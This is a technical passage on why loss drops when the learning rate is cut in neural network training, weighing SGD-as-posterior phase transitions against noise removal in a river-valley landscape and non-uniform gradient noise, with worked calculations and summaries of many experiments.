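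Neural networks also break the fourth assumption, because their loss is flat in many directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* simulates SGD on one model with an ordinary minimum and one without. Both simulations use 200 data points, batches of 10 and η = 0.1, the learning rate that matches the posterior if c = 1. The first model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, and the distribution of SGD's positions was close to the posterior. The second model mixes two normal distributions, and its posterior has long ridges along which the fit hardly changes. On this model, SGD behaved like a sampler rather than an optimizer in that its average position, (0.31, 0.20), was much closer to the posterior's average, (0.34, 0.24), than to the best-fitting point, (0.49, 0.14).

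Its cloud still had a different shape from the posterior. According to the simulation's commentary, the normal approximation overestimates the variances about tenfold, but the formula in the code omits the factor η, which is 0.1. With η included, the two predicted variances are 0.0052 and 0.0004, compared with measured values of 0.0045 and 0.0005. The approximation still gives the wrong direction for the cloud.

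### Raising the batch size instead of cutting the rate

If temperature depends on η/B, enlarging the batch can cool a run just as lowering the learning rate does. Time t advances by η for every B examples, or η/B per example, so two changes that reduce η/B by the same factor also slow t equally. The two loss curves should therefore coincide when plotted against the number of examples seen.

*Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (Smith, Kindermans and colleagues, 2017) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. It compared three schedules for training one image classifier. The first divided η by 5 at fixed points in training, the second multiplied B by 5 at the same points, and the third increased B once and cut η after that. The training losses were almost identical, including the marked drops at the first two changes. The schedules also matched closely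 in test accuracy under each optimizer tried, which were plain SGD, two kinds of momentum and Adam.

With batches capped at 5,120 images, the larger batches gave a median accuracy of 94.2% over five runs, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary schedule, and took about 29,000 updates instead of 80,000. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images, Smith and colleagues replaced the first of three tenfold learning-rate cuts with an increase in batch size from 8,192 to 81,920 images. Two runs reached 78.1% and 76.8%, compared with 78.7% and 77.8% for two runs that only cut the learning rate.

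Jastrzębski and colleagues found a similar match when they repeatedly raised and lowered the noise, either by alternating the batch size between 128 and 640 or by alternating the learning rate between 0.001 and 0.005. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) later proved that raising the batch size can replace lowering the learning rate for SGD on linear regression with noisy data, though it derives a different exchange rate between the two for methods like Adam.

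Learning rate and batch size can be exchanged only within limits. A batch that contains the whole dataset has no gradient noise, so Smith and colleagues advise increasing the batch size only to about a tenth of the dataset. They also had to normalize activations within small groups of fixed size, because ordinary batch normalization makes the average gradient depend on the batch size B. Momentum with coefficient m raises the temperature by a factor of 1/(1 − m), which in theory a larger batch can offset. But when they raised m from 0.9 to 0.98 and enlarged the batch accordingly, median accuracy fell to 93.5%. Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied the learning rate η and B by the same factor, which in theory should change nothing, but the learning curves separated once the factor became large. With a smaller dataset, they separated at a smaller factor.

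In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended the result to language models. They trained LLaMA-2-style models with AdamW and changed the noise once, after 10 billion tokens. The loss curve was nearly the same whether they divided η by 16, multiplied B by 16, or divided η by 4 and multiplied B by 4. Dividing η by 4 alone gave a clearly different curve. Surprisingly, the simple ratio η/B worked here, although it was derived for plain SGD.

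If decay works by removing noise, it should matter less when there is little noise to remove. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) reports a result of this kind for language models trained with very large batches, where a constant learning rate combined with weight averaging generally beat cosine decay. But averaging also removes noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the loss falls after a learning-rate cut because the noise falls, rather than because the steps are shorter. They cannot distinguish a phase change from a reduction in thermal noise, because both depend on T and the curves would coincide in either case.

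### How a cut could carry a network into another phase

Once SGD has a temperature, the free energy of a phase applies to SGD too. Replacing nβ with 2B/(ηc) turns a critical value of nβ into a critical learning rate. The stationary distribution puts more probability on the simple phase above that rate and on the complex phase below it.

In the toy model of superposition, the posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon near nβ = 601. With batches of 20 and c = 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the critical learning rate would be 40/601, or about 0.067. Halving η from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise nβ from 400 to 800 and the hexagon's share of the probability from 3% to 97%. The average loss would fall by about 0.026, compared with 0.009 if the posterior stayed in the pentagon phase. If this view is right, doubling the batch size to 40 should double the critical learning rate, which an experiment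 could refute.

In a large network the same mechanism could produce a smooth drop. Suppose the network can learn many separate patterns, each of which raises λ by 1 and lowers the loss by some amount ΔL. Ignoring the constants in the free energy, learning a pattern pays off when

ΔL > log(nβ)/(nβ)

At nβ = 9,100 the threshold is about 0.001, and a tenfold cut in η lowers it to about 0.000125. All the patterns with gains between these two values would become favourable during the cooldown, each at its own temperature. A gradual cooldown would then spread many small transitions over its whole length, and the total loss would follow the schedule closely. This is the reading of the cooldown curves that best supports the cooling view, but nobody has counted such transitions in a real run.

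Some measurements do fit the predicted trade between depth and width. For two ordinary bowls, Jastrzębski and colleagues derive the ratio of probabilities

p(deep)/p(wide) = √(det H_wide / det H_deep) · exp(ΔL/T)

where ΔL is the difference in loss at the bottom, and the determinant of H is larger for a narrower bowl. Cooling increases the exponential and leaves the square root alone, so the deep bowl gains. They trained small networks on pictures of clothing with many combinations of η and B. Runs with a higher η/B ended at points with lower curvature, as the formula suggests for hotter runs. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, caution that the paper's more specific relation between noise and width may fail outside the special case in which the noise covariance equals the Hessian.

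Zhou and colleagues state the same trade-off as a theorem about basins, for an optimizer that rescales its steps in a way that cancels the differences in noise. They compared language models trained for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Along a random direction in weight space, the large-batch models lay in deeper valleys and the small-batch models in wider ones. But the model with the largest batch was also trained on 16 times as much data as the one with the smallest, which could have deepened its valley regardless of temperature. A slice through the loss around one network also cannot show whether two networks lie in different phases or at different heights in the same phase.

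A training run also doesn't necessarily move to the configuration with the lower free energy. In Chen and colleagues' runs, nβ was 8,000/c, so the stationary distribution favoured the hexagon throughout unless c was above 13. Even so, none of the runs went from pentagon to hexagon.

### Critical periods as a test of temperature

Garrett Baker has proposed that each additional epoch (one pass through the dataset) also lowers the temperature, acting like a rise in β. In this picture, a run moves easily between phases while it is hot, but at some point it becomes too cold to leave the phase it is in.

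To test this, Baker repeated an experiment that Achille and colleagues devised in 2019. A network trains first on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then on sharp ones. The later the switch, the worse its final accuracy on sharp images, until the damage levels off. Animals have similar critical periods, after which normal input no longer repairs the effects of early deprivation. On Baker's account, a network switched late is too cold to leave the phase it learned from blurred images. Smaller batches keep the network hotter, so they should let it recover from a later switch.

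The results partly agree. The accuracy curve bent between epochs 80 and 100 with batches of 128, and between epochs 120 and 160 with batches of 64. Training with the smaller batches also takes twice as many updates per epoch, so the bend came after roughly three times as many updates. If the critical period were a fixed number of updates, it would have ended in fewer epochs with the smaller batches. With batches of 256, the position of the bend was unclear.

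The link to phases is weaker. Accuracy declined smoothly as the switch came later, whereas two competing phases would probably produce a jump. Baker suggests that many phases may be involved. The estimated λ only loosely indicated where the critical period ended. The temperature formula also contains no epoch count, so at constant η and B, more epochs cool the run only if c falls. This could happen as the network fits its examples and their gradients shrink, but Baker did not measure c. Finally, if the mechanism is that a run gets stuck as it cools, lowering the learning rate could just as well prevent a change of phase as cause one.

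### Slow diffusion and a tempered stationary state

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to connect SGD with posteriors in networks that have flat directions. It starts from how far the weights travel. In ordinary random motion, the distance from the starting point grows as t^(1/2), but late in training a neural network's weights usually spread more slowly.

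Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare this to water seeping through porous ground. The pores are the low-loss weights, whose volume depends on λ. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly a run spreads into that volume. The distance then grows as

t^(d_s/(2λ))

For a language model with a million weights trained on children's stories, they report λ = 32 and d_s = 21.4, so the distance grows roughly as the cube root of time. The curve fits well, with an r² of 0.98, which supports slow diffusion. But the fit provides little information about λ, because they obtain d_s by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so any value of λ would fit equally well.

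Within a region where the diffusion has constant strength D, their equation has the stationary state exp(−γL/D). The factor γ multiplies the gradient, and they set it to 1. The result is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and nβ = 1/D. They estimate the strength of the diffusion as

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

where ξ is a length scale over which the theory averages out local detail. Since D depends on λ, each phase has its own temperature, and SGD can visit a phase more or less often than the posterior would, depending on how accessible it is.

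One test of the stationary state used the moons dataset, 512 points in two interlocking crescents. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units learned to separate the crescents, starting from 500 random initializations. Each run used SGD with η = 0.01 and batches of 128 for 200 epochs. Langevin sampling approximated the posterior. The solutions were then grouped into clusters to compare how often each method landed in each cluster. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After a correction for this with the tempering formula, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

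That number is less impressive than it looks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the length scale, ξ = 0.5, by checking which values made the theoretical and observed SGD distributions agree. They also started the Langevin sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and λ, so the two methods were likely to find the same clusters. Each SGD run lasted only 800 updates, which is short for a test of long-run behaviour. They describe diffusion as faster where λ is small, but this holds only for ξ above 1. At ξ = 0.5, diffusion is faster where λ is larger, with D = 4 at λ = 2d_s and D = 1 at λ = d_s.

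Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that the theory does not cover learning-rate schedules, and the moons test used a single learning rate. The formula does not predict cooling either. If γ is the learning rate and D stays fixed, cutting the rate flattens exp(−γL/D), which amounts to heating. If D is proportional to the learning rate, as in the paper's appendix, the rate cancels, so cutting it does not change the stationary state. The claim that a tenfold cut multiplies nβ by ten therefore still depends on the derivation that assumes equal noise in all directions.

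## The case that decay only removes noise around one solution

In a simpler account of decay, the run stays near one solution throughout, and the drop in loss is only thermal loss disappearing.

### A river at the bottom of a valley

Wen and colleagues make this account precise by picturing the loss landscape as a river valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. At a high η, gradient noise bounces the weights between the walls while they drift down the valley. The bouncing keeps the loss high and hides the progress from this drift. When η falls, the weights settle towards the floor, and the loss drops to the floor's level at the point they had already reached along the valley.

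Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the direction of least curvature. The loss must curve upward much more strongly in every other direction, and the river must turn slowly. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) uses this picture to study why momentum speeds up training.

### How much loss the shaking adds

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, reduce the valley to two variables. With f(y) for the height of the floor, their toy loss is

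ℓ(x, y) = f(y) + ½a(y)x²

where y is the position along the river, x is the distance from the floor, and a(y) is the curvature of the walls. Because x changes much faster than y, we can hold y fixed and treat x as a single weight in a bowl of curvature a. For small steps its variance is then T/a, as for any quadratic loss. Here T is the SGD temperature, ησ²/2, and σ² is the variance of the batch gradient (c/B for equal noise). The average excess loss is ½a times the variance of x, which is T/2, or ¼ησ².

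The curvature cancels because the weights move farther in a flatter direction, but each unit of distance raises the loss less. The result equals the posterior's thermal loss, λ/(nβ), so the loss follows the same linear law in a tempered posterior that stays in one phase and in an SGD run that stays in one valley.

Wen and colleagues prove a version for d weights. After an initial settling period, the expected loss exceeds the loss on the river by

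(d − 1)ησ²/2

plus small errors. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The river is a straight line.
- The noise is normal, with the same variance σ² in all d − 1 directions across the valley and none along the river.
- The rate η is small, and the walls are close to quadratic.
- The run starts on the river and is very unlikely to leave its neighbourhood.

The constant appears to be twice as large as it should be, since summing ¼ησ² over d − 1 quadratic walls gives (d − 1)ησ²/4. The factor of ½ is correct during the decay schedule that Wen and colleagues analyse next, because the fluctuations lag behind the falling learning rate. Either way, the thermal loss is proportional to η. The theorem assumes a single valley, so it shows that one valley is enough to produce the drop, but not that real runs stay in one.

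A high learning rate can make more progress than a low one even while it gives a higher loss. Suppose the loss is ½x² − 0.01y, where x runs across the valley and y along it, and the gradient noise has variance σ² = 8 in x and zero in y. Over 10,000 steps from x = 0 at η = 0.1, movement along y lowers the loss by 0.1, but noise in x adds about 0.2, so the loss ends about 0.1 above its starting value. At η = 0.01, movement along y lowers the loss by only 0.01 and the noise adds about 0.02, for a net rise of about 0.01. If we then cut the faster run's rate to 0.01, the noise adds only about 0.02 and the loss falls to about 0.08 below its starting value, well under the slower run's.

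Liu and colleagues also work out how quickly this happens. Suppose x has settled at a rate η_A and the rate suddenly falls to η_B. After t steps the thermal loss is

¼σ²η_B + ¼σ²(η_A − η_B) exp(−2aη_B t)

In the example, the gap to the new level shrinks by 2% per step and is almost gone after 300 steps. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, this would take 30,000 steps. The loss of a network with many different curvatures should therefore fall steeply right after the learning-rate cut, then keep falling slowly for a long time.

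A phase change would more likely begin with a delay. The run would stay near the old solution until it moved to a new one by chance, at a time that varies between runs. The loss would fall to its new level only after that move.

### A straight line in GPT-2

To test the linear law, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, with Adam. Each run had 2,000 steps of warmup, 7,000 steps at a rate of 0.0006 and a cooldown of 1,000 steps. Only the final rate, η_min, differed. Except at very low final rates, the validation loss followed

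loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min

On this line, going from no cooldown to a final rate of 0.0001 lowers the loss from 3.211 to 3.156.

If a phase change had occurred within this range, the points should have fallen on two lines. The phase that takes over on cooling has a lower floor and a higher slope, λ, so below some critical rate the losses would drop to a lower, steeper line. Many small transitions could blur this step into a smooth curve, but there is no reason to expect that curve to be straight.

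The line did not fit at the lowest final rates. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose again below that. If a phase change had led these runs to a deeper solution, their loss would have fallen below the line, not above it. Liu and colleagues attribute the misfit to cooling too fast, because the weights barely move once η is tiny and cannot finish settling. In other runs, they found this error negligible when the cooldown lasted at least 3,000 steps. Very low final rates also do not always raise the loss. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), lowered the loss of cosine runs by letting the rate fall to zero or nearly zero instead of a tenth of its peak.

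The slope also gives an estimate of how many directions are steep. Liu and colleagues approximate Adam by an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient. Its thermal loss per direction is √(π/32) · ση, which is again proportional to η and independent of curvature. With a measured noise of σ ≈ 0.00007, a slope of 110 corresponds to about 5 million directions, or 4% of the parameters. This estimate is rough because the calculation ignores momentum and gives every direction the same noise. Since curvature cancels, the 5 million are the directions that had time to respond to the change in rate, rather than those above some threshold of steepness.

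Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, found a similar regularity in whole loss curves. Their formula has one term for the area under the learning-rate curve and another for the extra loss reduction during annealing. Wen and colleagues point out that these terms match the two parts of their own theorem, progress along the river and the removal of shaking. After fitting the formula to one or two training curves, Tissue and Wang could predict the loss at every step under other schedules. A large transition at a critical learning rate would make these predictions inaccurate, though small transitions could go unnoticed in the fit.

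### Which predictions improve

Why would a language model have steep walls at all? Wen and colleagues suggest that they come from words that nobody could predict with certainty. They illustrate this with an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the best solution, the total curvature belonging to a city is

1 − Σ_j P_j²

where P_j is the probability of name j. A city where everyone is called Ken has zero curvature, while one with ten equally common names has 0.9. The predictable cities form the river and the unpredictable ones form the walls. Training on this language with a constant rate and then a cooldown reproduced the familiar loss curve.

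They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences in the same language, once at a constant rate and once with decay. The more unpredictable a city's names were, the more the decay run gained over the constant one (rank correlation 0.39). On the predictable cities, the decay run was slightly worse. So decay mostly improved the calibration of uncertain guesses and did not help the model learn more facts. A move to a more complex solution would more likely bring new facts or patterns. But the artificial data were built to separate the two effects, and ordinary text may not separate them so cleanly.

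### The path from the start to the end of a cooldown

The river-valley account also predicts how the loss changes along a straight line between two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. If two checkpoints from the constant-rate stage lie at independent random points on the valley walls, their midpoint has half their average excess loss, so the loss should dip in the middle of the line. Along a line from the start of a cooldown to its end, the loss should instead fall steadily, with (1 − s)² of the excess remaining after a fraction s of the way to the floor.

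Wen and colleagues measured the loss along the line between pairs of checkpoints from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Between checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens of constant-rate training, the loss dipped and then rose again. When they instead decayed the rate over the 5 billion tokens after the first checkpoint, the loss fell smoothly along the line from that checkpoint to the decayed one. Hägele and colleagues saw the same smooth fall in their models and concluded that the cooldown moves directly within one connected basin.

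In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) repeated the test on a language model with 160 million parameters and a convolutional network with 334,000, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Both networks showed a valley between two late constant-rate checkpoints and a steady descent across the cooldown. Because the valley also appeared in the image classifier, unpredictable words can be at most part of the explanation.

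If the cooldown had carried the run over a barrier into another phase, the loss along the line would probably have shown a hump, and none of the three studies reports one. But the steady descent by itself only rules out phases with a barrier between them, and some phases have none. For example, if a broad plain slopes gently into a narrow pit, cooling moves most of the probability from the plain to the pit, yet the loss never rises along a straight line from one to the other. The loss would then fall fastest near the end of the line, whereas in a bowl it falls fastest at the start.

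Belloni and colleagues also extracted the main direction in which the weights moved during the last fifth of the constant-rate stage and during the first fifth of the cooldown. They then measured the curvature along each direction at the point where the two stages meet. In both networks, the curvature was higher along the cooldown direction. We would expect this if the run moves along the flat valley floor before the cooldown and down the steep walls once it begins, whereas a move to a distant solution could be in any direction, steep or flat.

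They also checked at regular intervals whether the downhill direction still pointed partly towards the final weights. It did in nearly all cases for both networks. A run that had to climb out of one basin before entering another would fail this check during the climb, although the check could miss a brief climb between two samples.

### Predicting the end of training from a single bowl

A stricter test is to train on a convex quadratic approximation of the loss instead of the real loss. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, using a language model with 150 million parameters. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training and built an approximation around each. They then continued training from each checkpoint on its approximation, with the original schedule, and evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss.

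When started halfway through training, the convex quadratic approximation failed almost immediately. When started 90% of the way through, it predicted the decrease in loss to within a tenth for another 8.4% to 10% of the token budget, depending on the batch size. A convex quadratic has only one basin, so the decrease in loss over this last stretch can be explained without a second one.

The result does not transfer directly to a sharp cooldown. The runs used cosine decay, which changes η only slightly at the end. Meterez and colleagues also evaluated a running average of the weights, and this averaging had already removed much of the noise.

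Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues study the cooldown more directly in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025). They computed an upper bound on the loss under the warmup-stable-decay schedule for convex functions, which have no separate basins. Belloni and colleagues describe this bound as strikingly similar to the loss curve of a real language model. The sudden drop in the curve is therefore not evidence of a second basin. However, the bound applies to SGD on convex losses, and neither condition holds exactly for a language model trained with AdamW.

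### Why sharper curvature does not prove a phase change

In both networks that Belloni and colleagues studied, the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the loss, tended to rise during the cooldown. This seems to favour a phase change, since the posterior also moves to narrower solutions as it cools, but sharpness can also rise within a single valley in at least two ways.

Gradient descent diverges in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a high rate keeps training out of the sharpest regions. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 20 to 200, which allows the curvature to grow. Meterez and colleagues found that language models train close to a similar limit at all the batch sizes they tried, and that noise sets the limit at small and medium batches.

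Noise also pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley. Liu and colleagues call this push an entropic force. Averaged over the shaking, the weights drift along the river as if the loss were

f(y) + ¼ησ² log a(y)

so narrow stretches carry a penalty that shrinks with η. Consider the loss ½(y − 1)² + ½e^(2y)x², whose gradient vanishes at only one point, (0, 1). With T = ησ²/2, the penalty is Ty and the drift stops at y = 1 − T. At T = 0.5 the walls there have a curvature of 2.7, and at T = 0.05 the curvature is 6.7. Cooling has moved the run to a place with lower loss and much steeper walls, yet no second solution exists.

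Up to a constant, the expression is also T times the free energy of a slice across the valley, so the river-valley account includes the same trade-off between depth and width that drives Bayesian transitions. Within one smooth valley, the best compromise changes continuously as T falls. If the expression had two separate minima along the river, cooling could make the run jump from one to the other, which would be a phase change and not just a reduction in noise.

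Finally, sharpness and λ measure different things. The losses ½w² and 50w² differ a hundredfold in curvature, but both have λ = ½. Greater curvature after a cooldown therefore doesn't show that the phase changed. Showing that would require a change in the estimated λ or in the structure of the solution, and greater curvature doesn't establish either.

### Cooldown shapes and averages of separate runs

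The final loss depends on how the learning rate falls as well as how far. Dremov and colleagues separated two reasons for this by repeating cooldowns from the same starting network with the data in different orders. For each cooldown shape, they averaged the final weights of the repeated runs. They defined the variance as the runs' average loss minus the loss of the averaged weights, and the bias as the remaining gap between the averaged weights and a reference from longer cooldowns.

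Decay schedules that kept the learning rate η high for longer had low bias and high variance, and schedules that lowered it early had the reverse. In river-valley terms, a high rate carries the weights farther downstream but leaves them fluctuating more. The best single runs used schedules between these extremes, such as one where the rate falls as one minus the square root of the fraction of time elapsed.

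These averages also test for phases. If some data orders had led into a new phase and others had not, the averaged weights would have landed between two solutions, usually at a high loss. In a separate experiment, Dremov and colleagues ran four cooldowns on different portions of data, and for every cooldown shape the average did better than the individual runs. The gain was largest for the shapes with the highest variance, as expected if averaging removes noise. The runs did not scatter among several phases, though all of them could still have crossed into the same new one.

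Plots of the loss around the network show the valley fairly directly. Dremov and colleagues drew one axis from the start of the cooldown to its end and the other along ten consecutive optimizer steps. At the start of the cooldown, a valley ran along the first axis. It was less distinct halfway through, and by the end the plot showed a plain basin instead.

The gradients also showed the bouncing. Before the cooldown, each new gradient tended to point against the running average of recent ones, which happens when a noisy step overshoots and the next gradient pulls the weights back. During the cooldown, the alignment between each new gradient and that average rose until it was slightly positive.

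### Averaging the weights without cutting the rate

If decay only removes noise around one solution, averaging checkpoints saved at a constant learning rate η should be able to replace it. Averaging partly cancels the noise, even though the run itself never cools. If the loss drop required the run to cool into a new phase, averaging checkpoints from the old phase should not reproduce it.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, derive an approximate equivalence between averaging checkpoints and decaying the learning rate. Each checkpoint equals an earlier one plus all the updates since, so averaging checkpoints gives the updates different weights. An equal average of four consecutive checkpoints, for example, weights the three updates between them by ¾, ½ and ¼, as a linear decay would. The match is only approximate because a run that decayed the learning rate would compute its later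 gradients at different parameter values.

One test of the idea used a model with 16.3 billion parameters, trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. One branch then decayed the rate over another 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. The other kept the rate constant on the same data and merged its checkpoints. The merged model averaged 63.95 across a set of benchmarks, against 62.67 for the decayed one. The test compared benchmark scores rather than losses, but this result would be hard to get if most of the benefit of decay came from a phase that only a cooler run can reach.

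Other comparisons are less favourable to averaging. In a 210-million-parameter language model, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging weights removed much of the excess loss from training at a constant learning rate but did not match a real cooldown. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested averaging on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. The performance of the averaged weights closely tracked that of a run with a faster decay. Replacing the decay schedule with averaging gave worse final results on every task except medical imaging, where results varied widely between runs. When the learning rate had already fallen to zero, averaging added almost nothing, presumably because little noise was left to remove.

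The remaining gap does not necessarily point to a phase change, because averaging has limitations of its own. It mixes in older weights from farther up the river, and if the river bends, the average lies off its course. In directions flat enough for the weights to wander slowly, the checkpoints all err to the same side, so averaging cancels little of the error.

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, measured this trade-off in small language models. They mixed the final weights with an average of recent checkpoints and scored the result in bits per byte, a form of loss. Compared with the final weights alone, a mixture containing 40% of the average scored 0.0008 better, and the average by itself scored 0.0007 worse. Raising the final learning rate from 5% to 15% of its peak made the unaveraged weights worse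 by 0.0038 but improved the partly averaged ones. The higher rate had added both progress and noise, and averaging removed enough of the noise for the progress to show. The effects are small, but they appeared in all five repetitions, and the pattern recurred with a different optimizer.

*Through the River* (2025) explains averaging in the same way, as cancelling oscillations across the valley. Together, the experiments suggest that removing noise accounts for most of the drop in loss, though they don't rule out a smaller contribution from something else.

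### Raising the learning rate again

Raising the learning rate again, the equivalent of heating, tests this account. If decay only reduced the noise around one solution, returning η to its old value should restore that noise, and the only lasting change should be the progress made along the river in the meantime. If the run had entered a deeper phase, it might stay there after the rate rose, just as supercooled water and ice can both exist at the same temperature. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

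An experiment that Liu and colleagues designed to look for entropic forces can also test for hysteresis. They trained GPT-2-small at constant rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 for varying lengths of time, then brought every run to 0.0006 over 3,000 steps. This cooled the runs from 0.0012 and heated those from 0.0003. The final losses nearly coincided when plotted against the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which measures progress along the river. At the same sum, runs from the lower rates did slightly better, which Liu and colleagues explain by a valley that narrows downstream. A strongly hysteretic transition in this range should have separated the heated and cooled runs into two groups.

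Wen and colleagues designed WSD-S, a variant of warmup-stable-decay training that includes repeated heating. After each cooldown, WSD-S keeps the cooled weights and returns the learning rate directly to its peak, whereas the ordinary schedule resumes from the checkpoint before the cooldown. They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters this way, with cooldowns to a tenth of the peak rate ending at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens.

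At each of these points, the loss was within 0.006 of a separate cosine run planned for that length. WSD-S was also slightly better than the version that discards its cooldowns, at the same total compute. The earlier cooldowns thus did no lasting harm, and their steps still contributed to long-term progress. Both findings fit a decay that only reduces noise in the weights. They do not exclude a phase change that reverses quickly when the learning rate rises again, because that would have no lasting effect either.

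One result does show a lasting effect of the schedule. Wen and colleagues trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 50 billion tokens with either cosine decay or WSD-S, then continued each for another 50 billion with either schedule. The models that started with WSD-S ended with a lower loss, whichever schedule came second. Two rounds of cosine decay gave a loss 0.04 higher than two rounds of WSD-S, although the two schedules can give similar losses after a single round. Wen and colleagues suspect that training for too long at a low learning rate damages a model in a way that doesn't show up in its loss.

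A valley whose walls vary widely in curvature could produce the same effect without a change of solution. Cosine decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate averages 55% of the peak, compared with about 93% for WSD-S, so the cosine run travels less far down the river. But it has more time to settle in the flatter directions across the valley, where a short cooldown leaves the run partly unsettled. The two runs can then have equal losses for different reasons. Raising the learning rate again undoes the settling but not the progress down the river.

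## The case that gradient noise has no single temperature

Both accounts so far describe gradient noise with one number, the SGD temperature. That is enough to explain a drop in loss as thermal loss disappearing. But SGD samples a tempered posterior only if the same temperature holds in every direction of weight space, and gradient noise is usually far stronger in some directions than in others.

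### How far the weights spread in each direction

Let δ be the distance of the weights from a minimum, as a vector. In a quadratic bowl with Hessian H, the gradient at δ is Hδ. If the gradient of a single example has noise covariance C, a batch of B examples has covariance C/B. Each SGD step therefore changes δ to (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix, and adds a random kick with covariance η²C/B. Once the run has settled, the covariance Σ of δ is the same before and after a step:

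Σ = (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + η²C/B

Multiplying this out, cancelling Σ and dividing by η gives

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C + ηHΣH

For small steps the last term is negligible, which leaves the equation that Mandt and colleagues used.

Suppose H and C share the same principal directions, with curvature h_i and noise variance C_i in direction i. The equation then splits into one equation per direction, with the solution Σ_i = ηC_i/(2Bh_i). A Gibbs distribution at temperature T has variance T/h_i in the same bowl. Direction i therefore has its own temperature:

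T_i = ηC_i/(2B)

If two directions have curvatures 100 and 1, and the noise variance in each equals its curvature, then η = 0.001 and B = 10 give temperatures of 0.005 and 0.00005. The variance of the weights is temperature divided by curvature, so it is 0.00005 in both directions. A tempered posterior with a flat prior has a hundred times more variance along the low-curvature direction than along the high-curvature one, whatever the value of β. Cutting η reduces SGD's variance by the same factor in both directions, so SGD's distribution never matches any of these posteriors.

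If H and C do not share eigenvectors, gradient noise also correlates the weights along different eigenvectors of H. In coordinates aligned with H, the weight covariance is Σ_ij = (η/B)C_ij/(h_i + h_j), which is nonzero whenever the noise in directions i and j is correlated. The tempered posterior for the same quadratic loss has no such correlation.

### Why the loss does not reveal the difference

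As the earlier sum over diagonal entries showed, SGD's average excess loss does not depend on how the noise divides among the directions. It depends only on the total noise, tr C (the trace of C, which is the sum of its diagonal entries):

thermal loss = (η/4B) tr C

In the example, the steep direction contributes 0.0025 and the flat one 0.000025. Equal noise with the same trace would have a variance of 50.5 in each direction. Each direction would then contribute 0.00126, and the total would still be 0.002525, but the variance of the weights along the flat direction would be about 50 times as large.

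Under plain SGD, the loss would fall linearly with η, as it did in the GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues, however the noise was divided among directions.

The slope of that line measures tr C, not λ. The losses ½w² and 50w² both have λ = ½, but if noise is proportional to curvature, the second has a hundred times the thermal loss. Dividing the thermal loss by the average temperature always gives d/2, half the number of weights, which need not equal λ. Adding 98 weights with no curvature and no noise to the two-weight example leaves λ at 1 but raises d/2 from 1 to 50.

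Experiments that trade learning rate against batch size also can't show whether the noise is equal in all directions. The ratio η/B multiplies the temperature T_i in every direction i, so two runs with the same ratio have the same distribution of weights, whatever its shape. The matching loss curves of Smith and colleagues are therefore no evidence of equal noise.

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, checked these predictions on a simulated problem with ten weights. The curvatures ranged from 1 to 100, and the noise variances ranged from 0.5 to 5 along randomly chosen directions. After 10,000 steps with batches of 64, the average excess loss was 0.00043, compared with 0.00042 when the noise had the same trace but was equal in every direction. Even with uneven noise, the excess loss divided by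 η/B was the same for eight combinations of η and B.

The difference appeared only in measurements of individual directions, in runs with a decaying learning rate. Along the three noisiest directions, the variance was 1.76, 1.33 and 1.35 times its value under equal noise. The covariance equation predicts 1.77, 1.40 and 1.33. These results confirm the equation and show that decay does not even out the noise. They do not show how uneven the noise is in a neural network, since the problem was synthetic.

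The trace rule does not hold for large steps. The large-step correction described earlier raises the thermal loss more in steep directions than in flat ones, so the loss depends on which directions the noise is in. The loss also grows faster than linearly in η.

### A potential other than the loss

The cloud around a minimum still has the form of a Gibbs distribution, though for a different energy. With shared directions, its density is proportional to exp(−2BΦ/η), where

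Φ = ½ Σ_i (h_i/C_i) δ_i²

and the sum runs over directions. Each curvature is divided by the noise in its direction, so a noisy direction looks flatter than it is.

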